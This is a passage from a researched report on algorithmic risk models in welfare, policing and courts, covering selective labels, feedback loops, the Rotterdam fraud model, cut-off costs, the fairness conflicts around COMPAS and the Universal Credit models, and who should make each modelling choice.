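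Inputs can have the same fault as targets. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict strokes. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who often go to the doctor. Such an input can make a model better at predicting a faulty target and worse at finding need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the hospital case to study how the choice of inputs matters when the target is faulty.

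### Cases with no recorded outcome

The hospital at least knew every patient's costs. The invented agency knows the outcome only for the claims it reviewed, which is the problem of selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as

Y = Z × Y\*.

Y\* is the true outcome, which is 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Z is 1 if someone selected the claim for review and 0 if nobody did. The recorded outcome, Y, can therefore be 0 either because the claim was correct or because nobody reviewed it.

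Suppose the agency has two districts, A and B, each with 50,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrong. Most examiners work in A, so they review 4,000 randomly chosen claims there and 1,000 in B. At that 2% error rate, they find 80 errors in A and 20 in B. If the engineers count every unreviewed claim as correct, the model estimates the risk as 80 in 50,000 for A (0.16%) and 20 in 50,000 for B (0.04%). A looks four times as risky as B because examiners reviewed four times as many claims there.

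Training the model only on reviewed claims solves the problem, but only because the examiners chose claims at random. The error rates are then 80 in 4,000 for A and 20 in 1,000 for B, both the correct 2%. If the 1,000 reviews in B had instead followed tip-offs from the public and found 100 errors, the same method would give 10% for B and 2% for A, making B look five times as risky.

| How B's 1,000 reviews came about | Unreviewed claims counted as correct | Reviewed claims only | True rate |
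|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 20 errors found | A 0.16%, B 0.04% | A 2%, B 2% | 2% in both |
| After tip-offs, 100 errors found | A 0.16%, B 0.20% | A 2%, B 10% | 2% in both |

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains the error in general terms. Engineers estimate how likely an outcome is for people whom an official already expected to have it, but believe the estimate applies to any given person. Bail is the usual example, because courts see new offences before trial only among the defendants they release. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds the example of child welfare, where an agency can observe a later placement in foster care only if it chose to investigate the family.

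People often describe what follows from such records as "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that this is sometimes the reverse of the truth. In their model, police search a pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband, judged on everything the officer can see, reaches some threshold c. For Black pedestrians the threshold is only c − τ, where τ measures the officers' bias. An algorithm trained on the searches then estimates

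(average risk of people with these recorded features) + (extra risk that officers saw and the database lacks).

The extra term exists because officers search people who behave suspiciously, and nobody records the behaviour. As τ grows, officers search Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, so the extra term shrinks for them and stays the same for White pedestrians. It would vanish for Black pedestrians if the police searched all of them. An algorithm trained on searches by more biased police therefore rates Black pedestrians as less risky, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. If the engineers instead count unsearched people as carrying nothing, or train the algorithm to predict whom officers search, the algorithm inherits the bias.

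The two districts show both effects. Counting unopened files as correct penalises the district that examiners checked more often, while training only on reviewed claims penalises the district where they opened files only on strong suspicion. The theorem depends on some strong assumptions, including that police honestly record what their searches find and that bias takes the form of a lower threshold for searching. It also compares more biased police with less biased police, so it doesn't show that an algorithm trained on either group's records is fair. It does mean that knowing past officials were prejudiced isn't enough to tell which group a model will disadvantage. One also has to know which cases the engineers used and what outcomes they assigned to the cases nobody had checked.

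### When new records confirm the model

In the first version, where A appears four times as risky, the agency follows the model and sends all 5,000 reviews to A. They find 100 wrong claims there and none in B, where nobody looked. Every error on file is now in A, as the model predicted. But the agency also found 100 errors before it had a model. Its reviews still succeed 2% of the time, no better than random choice, and the agency could detect the fault from this rate.

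How fast the records drift depends on how the agency uses the scores. If it divided its reviews in proportion to last year's findings, A would again get 4,000 and B 1,000, and on average the false fourfold gap would stay the same. If it sent every review to the district with the higher score, within a year the new records would show findings only in A.

Police forces have the same problem when they predict where to patrol. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that the patrol software PredPol marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). Officers who patrol a hotspot make arrests there, and the arrests become training data for the next prediction.

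*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why this happens. Police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, since they don't depend on where officers patrol, but they cannot remove it. The paper's remedy changes the data that go into the software, not the software itself, so a police force could use it with a purchased product whose code it cannot access. For the invented agency, the simplest such change would be to divide the errors found in each district by the number of random reviews there. That gives 2% for both districts, provided that B still gets some reviews.

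Prison can create a different loop, which better records would not expose. Laufer followed his Philadelphia study with a model of courts assessing the same person repeatedly. In the model, a high score makes prison more likely, prison raises the person's real risk, and the next score is higher. Unlike the policing loop, where a false prediction only looks true, this loop makes the prediction true, so the tool would do well on an accuracy check.

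### Learning about the cases nobody chose

Random reviews are the most reliable remedy for selective labels. If the invented agency uses 500 of its 5,000 reviews on randomly chosen claims, it will find about 10 errors. It would have found fewer than 50 by using those reviews on the lowest-scoring claims flagged by the model, so it will miss fewer than 40 additional errors a year. The information also accumulates slowly. With 250 random reviews in each district, the agency should expect 5 errors in each, but chance could easily make it 7 and 3. It would need to pool several years of results before drawing conclusions about districts, and even more for smaller groups. Random checks after launch serve a similar purpose.

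Courts can hardly release defendants at random, but they often assign them to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. A study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and others (2018) used these differences in leniency. The same method works for examiners. Suppose two examiners each receive 10,000 claims at random. The first opens 400 files and finds 40 errors, and the second opens 800 and finds 60. If the second would open every file the first would, plus 400 more, those 400 contained 20 errors. This gives an estimated error rate of 5% for claims the first examiner narrowly decided not to open. The estimate doesn't cover claims that neither would open, and it fails if the second examiner opens more files because she is worse at choosing them.

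Where neither method is available, the agency can still calculate a range for the number of wrong claims. If every review in a year was in A, the number in B could be anything from 0 to 50,000. The 1,000 tip-offs show that at least 100 claims in B were wrong, or 0.2%, and at most 49,100. If the agency assumes that claims without a tip-off are no more likely to be wrong than claims with one, the upper limit falls to 10%. The range of 0.2% to 10% includes A's rate of 2%, so the tip-offs are no reason to call B the riskier district. Reporting a model's estimate of 10% for B without the range treats the upper limit as the actual rate.

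*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives two conditions under which exact answers are possible. Among people with the same recorded features, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of person must have some chance of selection. Tip-offs violate the first condition, and sending all reviews to A violates the second. When officials act on facts missing from the database, as judges do, the paper offers only bounds, and only for a specific way of weighing errors.

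Another proposal is to use the officials' judgement where they agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests treating the outcome as known in cases where experts are very confident, and learning from real outcomes elsewhere. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this in simulations based on a child maltreatment hotline. That version gave the best results in every set-up except the one where it was expected to fail. The results are encouraging, but the method is risky outside a simulation because officials can confidently agree on a wrong judgement, which would then be included in the training data as if it were correct.

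### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam had records from random reviews but mixed them with its other records. Its model can be inspected unusually closely because Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, asked dozens of cities for the code behind their systems and only Rotterdam handed it over. The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture, whose paper about the system promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to the Pulitzer Center. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. Some had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and, by some accounts, counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there.

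The model's target was whether an earlier investigation had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not. The city described the model as detecting fraud, but it also learned from honest mistakes. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, a technology magazine, established that the training data came from 12,707 past investigations. The city had chosen some people to investigate at random, some after anonymous tips, and some in "theme" investigations of particular groups. Lighthouse Reports found in internal documents that about half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. This resembles the tip-offs in district B, and the city could have seen the difference from its random sample.

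The training data also included few young people, although age was by far the most important of the model's 315 inputs and younger people got higher scores. Only 52 people in the data, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with nearly 7% of the city's welfare recipients. Other inputs included gender, neighbourhood, some twenty measures of language, and caseworkers' remarks on a person's appearance.

To test how each characteristic affected the scores, the reporters copied the training data, changed one characteristic for everybody and ran the model again. When they made everyone a woman in one copy and a man in another, the women were 1.25 times as likely to score in the top tenth. People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to score there as people with good Dutch. Parents were overrepresented in the top tenth by a factor of about 1.7, but when the reporters changed only the number of children,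 giving everyone one child, the figure dropped to 1.09, so most of the effect came from other characteristics that parents share. Changing several characteristics together had a larger effect, with a migrant mother more than five times as likely to be in the top tenth as a single Dutch man.

These tests show that the model raised scores because of gender and language. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the tests don't show whether the scores were wrong for women or migrants, because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations. Some of the altered records also describe unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

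By the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection. If that means it found 50% more breaches, about 32% of the people it flagged had broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the accuracy curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the improvement is small for a system that sends investigators into people's homes.

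Rotterdam accepted the general finding of bias and said it had changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021. Accounts differ on the reason for the suspension. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, while Lighthouse Reports and WIRED cite outside auditors' finding that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city's code also contained a test for whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test.

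In the opinion piece *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) objects to welfare models much as Narayanan objects to risk scores, arguing that a model that flags poor families at equal rates in every racial group can still amount to mass surveillance of the poor. Rotterdam answers that people on welfare must report changes in their lives, and that the longer an error runs, the worse the outcome for the person who has to repay. Both can be right. If the aim is to catch errors while they are small, the city could choose recent, correctable errors as its target and send a letter first, without a model of who is likely to commit fraud.

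### When people learn what the model looks for

All of these remedies assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed, but people may change their behavior in response to the system. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that in their model, nobody decides whether to carry contraband based on whom the police search. This assumption is harder to justify for a benefits agency, because claimants fill in the forms that supply the model's inputs.

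Suppose an agency's model predicts which claims contain errors, and it gives high scores to claims with round income figures because people who guess tend to round. Once claimants learn this, they can write €1,013 instead of €1,000. This lowers their score without making the guess more accurate, and the agency loses a useful signal. If the model instead gives high scores to claims without payslips, claimants may start sending payslips, and their claims will contain fewer errors. The agency should therefore check whether a claimant who changes an input would also change the outcome being predicted. Inputs such as age raise the opposite problem, because claimants can't change them at all, whether to game the score or to make their claims more accurate.

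Gaming can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Rotterdam's inputs included dozens of measures of appointments and other contact with the welfare office, and a claimant who suspects that asking for help will count against her may stop asking. The people who record the outcome being predicted can also change their behavior, as can the people being scored. If a hospital gives extra care by number of diagnoses, a doctor who wants a place for a patient has a reason to record one more, so a target closer to real need than spending may also be easier to manipulate.

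In a 2020 article, reprinted for students in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus treat it as a warning sign if earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behaviour. In such cases, they argue, an algorithm only hides the problems of a system that needs deeper change. Keeping the algorithm's inputs secret may delay gaming, but it also makes a wrong flag harder to dispute. Random reviews offer some protection without secrecy, because claimants who have learned how to get a low score are still as likely as anyone else to have their files selected.

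## Setting the cut-off and what follows from it

A model with a sensible target gives the invented agency a list of 100,000 claims, each with an estimated probability of wrong payment. The agency still has to set the cut-off and decide what happens when a claim is flagged. Both decisions are value judgements because they involve weighing harm to some people against harm to others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether courts should set a lower cut-off for violent crimes than for others. Anyone who answers yes thinks that missing a violent offender is worse than missing a thief, a judgement that past records cannot establish.

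The agency's model in earlier examples found 500 wrong payments among 5,000 flagged claims. Suppose a much better model finds 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong payments with the same number of flags. Even then, 3,800 of the 5,000 flagged claims, or 76%, are correct, because only 2% of all claims result in wrong payments.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a model. It makes 4,600 mistakes (3,800 wrong flags and 800 missed errors), so it classifies 95.4% of claims correctly. A model that never flagged anybody would classify 98% correctly but find none of the errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the same warning about reoffending. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model can be right more than 95% of the time by predicting that none of them will.

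### The same flags with two consequences

To compare ways of using the list, the agency needs to put a value on each result. Suppose a recovered claim is worth €1,000, a review costs €50 in staff time, and a wrongly stopped payment costs the household €400 in borrowing, late fees and missed meals.

If the agency reviews all the flagged claims, and its examiners sort every one correctly, the yearly result is

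1,200 × €1,000 − 5,000 × €50 = €950,000.

If it instead stops payment automatically on every flagged claim, it saves the cost of the reviews but harms 3,800 households:

1,200 × €1,000 − 3,800 × €400 = −€320,000.

Both calculations use the same model, scores and cut-off. By comparison, random review would lose €150,000, because the 100 claims recovered would be worth less than the cost of 5,000 reviews.

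The same values show where the cut-off should be. Let p be the probability that a particular claim is wrong. A review pays for itself if p × €1,000 is at least €50, so the break-even probability is 5%. Stopping a payment is worthwhile if p × €1,000 is at least (1 − p) × €400, which gives

p = 400 / (1,000 + 400) ≈ 28.6%.

If a correct stop brings a benefit b and a wrong one does harm c, the break-even probability is c / (b + c).

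These break-even points apply to the last claim above the cut-off, not to the average flagged claim. The agency is right about 24% of the claims it flags, but the probability of a wrong payment might be 90% for the highest-scoring claim and 6% for the 5,000th. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring claims contain 600 of the wrong payments and the other 4,000 flagged claims contain the remaining 600.

| Flagged claims | Wrong payments | Result of reviewing | Result of stopping payment |
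|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1,000 | 600 | €550,000 | €440,000 |
| Other 4,000 | 600 | €400,000 | −€760,000 |
| All 5,000 | 1,200 | €950,000 | −€320,000 |

An agency that stopped payment only on the top 1,000 claims would therefore gain overall, although it would wrongly stop 400 households' money. Reviewing those claims would be better still. A review costs €50 and a stop has an expected cost of (1 − p) × €400, so stopping without review is cheaper only when p exceeds 87.5%. The 28.6% figure matters when the agency has, or claims to have, no one to carry out a review.

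All of this requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 5% of the claims scored at 5% really are wrong. If the true share is 2%, a cut-off set at the apparent break-even point loses money on the claims near it. The AUC doesn't detect this error, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies of criminal risk tools publish calibration figures, so a court can't tell whether a stated risk of 35% is accurate.

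### What the values leave out

The €400 is the least reliable number in the calculation. A stopped payment may be a €100 nuisance for a household with savings, but it may cause an eviction for one already behind on the rent. The break-even probability for stopping payment is 9.1% if the harm is €100 and 66.7% if it is €2,000. An agency that uses one average for everybody will stop too many payments to the people it harms most. The calculation also gives equal weight to a euro recovered by the state and a euro lost by a poor household, which many people would not.

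Reviews also cost claimants money. If each of the 3,800 claimants whose claims were correct loses €250 in working time, travel and worry, the entire €950,000 gain disappears. A short telephone call might cost them €5 each. The agency can therefore reduce the harm of wrong flags without changing the model, by asking for less information and paying claimants while it checks.

The sum so far gives no value to finding underpayments, although they are large in real systems. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), which examines the British Department for Work and Pensions, estimates overpayments of £9.9 billion in 2025–26. Officials' mistakes caused underpayments of £1.2 billion, and claimants missed another £3.7 billion because of their own errors, such as not reporting a change that would have raised their benefit. Finding that a family should receive more is useful, but a cut-off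 based only on recovered money ignores it.

Who should set these values depends partly on how engineers and officials divide responsibility, but someone always sets them. An agency that flags as many claims as its staff can review has let its staffing budget set the cut-off, which will move whenever an examiner resigns.

### Equal treatment by one measure and not by another

So far every wrong flag has counted the same, whoever received it. Suppose the 100,000 claimants belong to two groups of 50,000, such as employees and self-employed people. The first group has 500 wrong claims and the second has 1,500. In each group, 24% of the model's flags are right and it catches 60% of the wrong claims, so it performs equally well in both by two reasonable standards.

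| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 500 | 1,500 |
| Wrong claims caught (60%) | 300 | 900 |
| Flags (24% of them right) | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| Wrong flags | 950 | 2,850 |
| Correct claimants | 49,500 | 48,500 |
| Share of correct claimants flagged | 1.9% | 5.9% |

A self-employed person who has filled in every form properly is three times as likely to be flagged as an employee who has done the same. This is because wrong claims are more common among the self-employed, while the model catches the same share of wrong claims in both groups and produces the same number of wrong flags for each one it catches. No engineer set it to treat the self-employed more harshly.

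The general formula takes one line to derive. Let p now be the base rate in a group, let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of wrong claims that the model catches, and let PPV (the positive predictive value) be the share of flags that are right. In a group of N people, the model catches TPR × p × N wrong claims, and each catch comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N correct claimants gives the false positive rate, the share of them who get a flag:

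FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different p, their FPRs must also differ, unless the model's flags are all correct or it identifies no true positives. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in her 2017 work on criminal risk scores. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for probability scores in 2016.

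The agency can choose which measure differs between the groups. It could lower the second group's false positive rate to 1.9% and keep 24% of flags right, but it would then catch only about 20% of that group's wrong claims, compared with 60% in the first group. To keep catching 60% at that false positive rate, it would need a model whose flags in the second group were right 49% of the time. It could also equalise the false positive rates by flagging nearly 2,000 more people in the first group whose claims were correct, but that would help nobody.

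### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that made COMPAS, examined the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

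| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. The best argument for this measure is that a person wrongly flagged has done nothing further to justify suspicion, and suffers a real loss if a court detains him. If such losses fall mostly on one racial group, that group can take little comfort in the tool's warnings being right equally often for everyone.

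Northpointe relied on the last row. A judge who sees a high score doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend, so she needs a given score to mean about the same risk whatever his race. By that standard COMPAS treated the groups similarly, and its flags were slightly more often right for Black defendants. Northpointe's best argument is that error rates among people who did or did not reoffend depend on each group's base rate of reoffending as well as on the tool. A court would generally have to apply different cut-offs by race to equalise those error rates, and so treat two defendants with the same estimated risk differently.

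If PPV and TPR in the formula stay at their values for Black defendants and only the base rate drops from 51% to 39%, the false positive rate falls from 44.9% to about 27%, not far above the 23.5% for white defendants. So most of the gap ProPublica found would appear with any tool that performed equally well in the two groups by Northpointe's measure. The rest arises because COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

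This supports Northpointe on the statistics but doesn't settle the dispute. Both sides measured reoffending from criminal records, which show charges rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and some flags that Northpointe counted as right for Black defendants would have counted as wrong for white defendants who behaved the same way. A tool can also be unfair to women by Northpointe's own standard. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite work showing that a tool that ignores sex can overstate women's risk, because women reoffend less often than men with the same record.

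The consequence of a flag should decide which measure gets priority. If a flag means jail, the false positive rate should weigh heavily, because jail severely harms people who would have stayed out of trouble. If it means a text message with the hearing date, wrong flags do little harm, and inequality among people who needed the reminder but didn't get one is more worrying. A court cannot remove the mathematical conflict between the measures, but it can make that conflict matter much less by choosing a milder consequence.

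### More caseworkers or a better model

When an agency is unhappy with its results, it can move the cut-off, improve the model or hire people. Vendors naturally offer the second option. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, work out when the third is better. Their agency wants to find the worst-off share β of a population, such as the jobseekers who will be unemployed longest, and has the staff to screen a share α. The value V of its system is the fraction of the worst-off whom it screens. If both outcomes and predictions follow bell curves, then

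V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β.

Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into a point on the standard bell curve. Φ₂ is the chance that a person's predicted and real outcomes both fall below their respective points, when the correlation between the outcomes is ρ. The model's R² is ρ².

Take an agency that screens a fifth of jobseekers to find the worst-off fifth, with an R² of 0.25. The formula gives a V of about 44%. Raising R² to 0.45 would lift it to 54%, while doubling the number of people screened would lift it to 69%. The second gain is about 2.4 times the first. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call this figure the prediction-access ratio, and their rule is to expand screening whenever

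cost of more screening / cost of better prediction < prediction-access ratio.

In this example, hiring is the better investment unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much as improving the model. More generally, they prove that if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency screens no more people than it is looking for, a small increase in screening adds at least as much as an equal small increase in R². They found a similar pattern in records on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, whose outcomes do not follow bell curves.

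Better prediction brings the largest gains when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. The median R² for life outcomes in the American survey described earlier was only 0.03, so an agency starting from there might gain a lot from a better model, if anyone could build one. The ratio compares numerically equal increases in R² and in screening, but their costs may differ. Raising R² by one point may require a year's research, while raising screening by one point may require a few salaries, so the ratio is of little use without local costs.

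The theory also assumes that screening somebody by mistake does no harm. This is reasonable for an interview about job training, but not for the invented benefits agency. If the agency hires staff to review another 5,000 claims and 6% turn out to be wrong, it recovers €300,000 at a cost of €250,000, a gain of €50,000. Alternatively, it could improve the model so that the original 5,000 reviews find 100 more errors, worth €100,000 before the cost of the improvement. Hiring looks better if the improvement costs more than €50,000 a year. But hiring also subjects 4,700 more correct claimants to a review, and if each of them loses more than about €11 as a result, the gain from hiring disappears. The better model would spare 100 correct claimants a review.

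Scarcity affects fairness as well as the number of people helped. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026), a mathematical study of rationing, compares serving categories strictly in order of rank with giving every category a fixed share of the places. In an invented example, a housing office has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 each from groups A and B. The high-risk category contains 90 people from A and 10 from B, the medium-risk category 510 from A and 390 from B, and the low-risk category 400 from A and 600 from B.

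With 1,000 places and a strict ranking, the office houses 60% of A and 40% of B. With 100 places, it houses 9% of A and 1% of B. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8, but members of A are now nine times as likely as members of B to get a home, up from one and a half times. An official who reports the gap in percentage points can claim progress while almost nobody from B gets a home. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking this ratio can grow without limit as places run out.

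Suppose the office instead reserves 50 of the 100 places for the high-risk category, 30 for the medium and 20 for the low. It then houses 7% of A and 3% of B, and if the budget halves, both percentages halve, so the ratio between them stays the same. But half of the high-risk applicants go without a home while 20 low-risk applicants get one. Whether that is fairer depends on why A has more high-risk members. If the score measures need properly, strict ranking houses the people in greatest need, and the disparity alone does not prove injustice. Still, Moon and Guha's result shows that a budget cut can change a system's effect on groups even if its code stays the same.

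An agency that waits for better data also loses chances to help. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, model an agency that learns more about each person every month but can no longer help those who have already been evicted or dropped out of school. If 100 tenants each have a 30% chance of eviction every month and 900 have a 5% chance, only about 34 of the first group are still in their homes after three months, against about 772 of the second. The agency knows much more about the remaining tenants, but those who were easiest to identify as at risk have mostly been evicted, and the rest are harder to rank. Shirali and colleagues show that high inequality in risk and a large budget both favour acting earlier. Their model assumes that each person's risk stays constant until help arrives, which is rarely true of tenants, but any agency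 that postpones help until its model is ready faces the same danger.

### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions now faces these choices with Universal Credit. The National Audit Office puts overpayments at 8.5% of spending on the benefit in 2025–26, down from 9.7% a year earlier. This is a share of spending, not of claims, so it cannot serve as a base rate for wrong claims. The department's main response is Targeted Case Review, in which staff check existing claims for errors. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, 1.15 million reviews had saved £581 million, or about £505 each.

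In 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model on live claims to help select cases for these reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department's assurance that its staff will always make the decision on a selected case. The permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. The department will keep some of the selection criteria secret, which it says is necessary to protect the benefit system.

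The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the plan, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. If that rate applies to the 1.15 million reviews, each error found saved roughly £2,400. The savings figure leaves out the burden on people in the other 79% of reviews, who had to prove that a correct claim was correct. A good model could reduce that share, but there is less room for improvement than in the invented agency. If today's reviews are a fair sample of claims, even a perfect model could raise the share of reviews that find errors only about fivefold, compared with fiftyfold at a base rate of 2%.

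The department's published fairness figures are for an older model that scores requests for advances, which are loans to new claimants waiting for their first payment. Staff decide each high-risk request without knowing that the model selected it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which assesses the year to March 2025, compares groups by how often the model referred their requests and how often staff then refused the advance. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral. A ratio of 1 means that a group's rate equals the comparison group's.

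| Group | Compared with | Referrals | Correct share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | Others | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(People aged 66 and over had a referral ratio of 49.24, but they made up 0.1% of the data.)

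The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were correct much less often, which is the clearest sign of a fault. The Department for Work and Pensions acknowledged that the model was not working as well as it should for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

The nationality results show the conflict between fairness measures in practice. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, which would satisfy Northpointe's standard. But since the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, it must have wrongly referred them at least 2.27 times as often per request. The department adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so some of the fraud in this group may come from people posing as non-UK nationals. If so, honest non-UK applicants face extra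 checks partly because of these impostors.

The department judged the results for couples and for people reporting an illness to be good because both ratios fell below 1, but that is too generous. It did not publish the underlying percentages, but if 40% of referrals of single claimants were correct, fewer than 10% of referrals of couples were. The model would then have wrongly referred couples about 25% more often per request than single claimants, despite referring them less often overall. Both ratios can therefore be below 1 for a group whose honest applicants bear a heavier burden. The department could estimate that burden directly, because it already sends a random sample of low-risk requests to staff as a check.

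How much the burden matters depends on the consequence, which is fairly mild here. The median delay for an approved high-risk request was one day, but the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and even a day can be long for someone asking for an advance to buy food. The benefit was modest too. According to the assessment, the model was about three times as effective at finding fraud as a random control group. But Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a departmental letter to MPs that puts the direct savings at under £5 million over three years from about 7,000 refused requests, or at most about £714 per refusal. According to the letter, the department's other controls prevented much more fraud.

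The department could avoid some of its errors without prediction. The National Audit Office reports that the department overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it did not take account of claimants' income from other benefits, although its own records show which benefits they receive. Connecting those records would require no cut-off and would not put honest claimants under suspicion.

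## Dividing the work between engineers and officials

Staff who check requests for Universal Credit advances can approve one that the model referred by mistake, but only the model's engineers can change it to stop it from referring the next applicant with the same features.

Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued in 1980 that front-line officials make much of a state's real policy. A statute may provide for help to families in need, but what a family gets depends on how much attention and leniency a particular official gives it. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) recounts how Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis showed in 2002 that computers shift this discretion to the people who design the system. Dedyaev adds that designers can soften a coded rule only by changing the system, whereas an official can soften a rule for one person.

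Suppose the invented agency asks for payslips within 14 days, and one claimant's employer has just gone bankrupt. An examiner who works by hand can give her another month. If software stops the payment on day 15, the examiner may agree that she should get more time but have no way to give it. Engineers would have to write an exception that applies to all claimants, test it and release it. But an examiner who works by hand can also give extra time to people she likes and refuse it to others, and nobody may notice.

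*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) argues that technology redistributes discretion rather than simply removing it. One example is SALER, which looks for irregularities in public contracts in the Spanish region of Valencia. Civil servants use its alerts as a starting point and may dismiss them. The paper also cites a Dutch study of subsidies in which the computer recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. Officials may therefore keep more discretion than a database suggests.

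Predictive systems move discretion further from officials than ordinary software does. Nobody writes the rule a fitted model applies, so the people who make the choices around fitting the model are the ones who influence that rule.

### Who makes each choice

The second column below generalises from the cases in this report rather than counting them. The third gives the usual position, which a statute may change.

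| Choice | Who usually makes it | Who has the authority | What engineers know | What officials know | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Engineers, from the columns available | The head of the agency, within the statute | Which outcomes the files contain, and how completely | What the benefit or penalty is for | The aim in plain words, the column chosen and the alternatives rejected |
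| Past records | Engineers | The head of the agency, on legal advice | Gaps, duplicates and changes in coding | Why earlier officials picked those cases, and what they left out of the file | Years and sources, and how each case came to be there |
| Cut-off | Engineers or a vendor, through a default setting, or the staffing budget | Policy-setters, who answer for missed cases and wrong flags | How many flags and errors each cut-off would produce | What a wrong flag costs a person | Expected right and wrong flags, and the values behind the choice |
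| Consequence | Managers, or whoever designs the workflow | Legislators and the head of the agency | What the software does automatically after a flag | What happens to a household when its payment stops | Each automatic step, its legal basis and who approved it |
| Updates | Engineers or a vendor | Whoever approved the thing that is changing | What changed in the code or data, and how the scores moved | New laws and local events that the records don't yet reflect | Date, reason, and how many people's results changed |
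| Permitted overrides | Screen designers, and line managers through staff targets | The head of the agency, unless the law reserves the decision to an official | Which options the screen offers, and how often staff use them | Facts for which the database has no field | Each override with its reason, and each option removed |

Neither engineers nor officials know enough to make these choices alone. Rotterdam's engineers could see that about half of the people in their training data had broken a rule. To understand that figure, they needed to know that some investigations had followed anonymous tips. Investigators know such details, but a spreadsheet may not include them.

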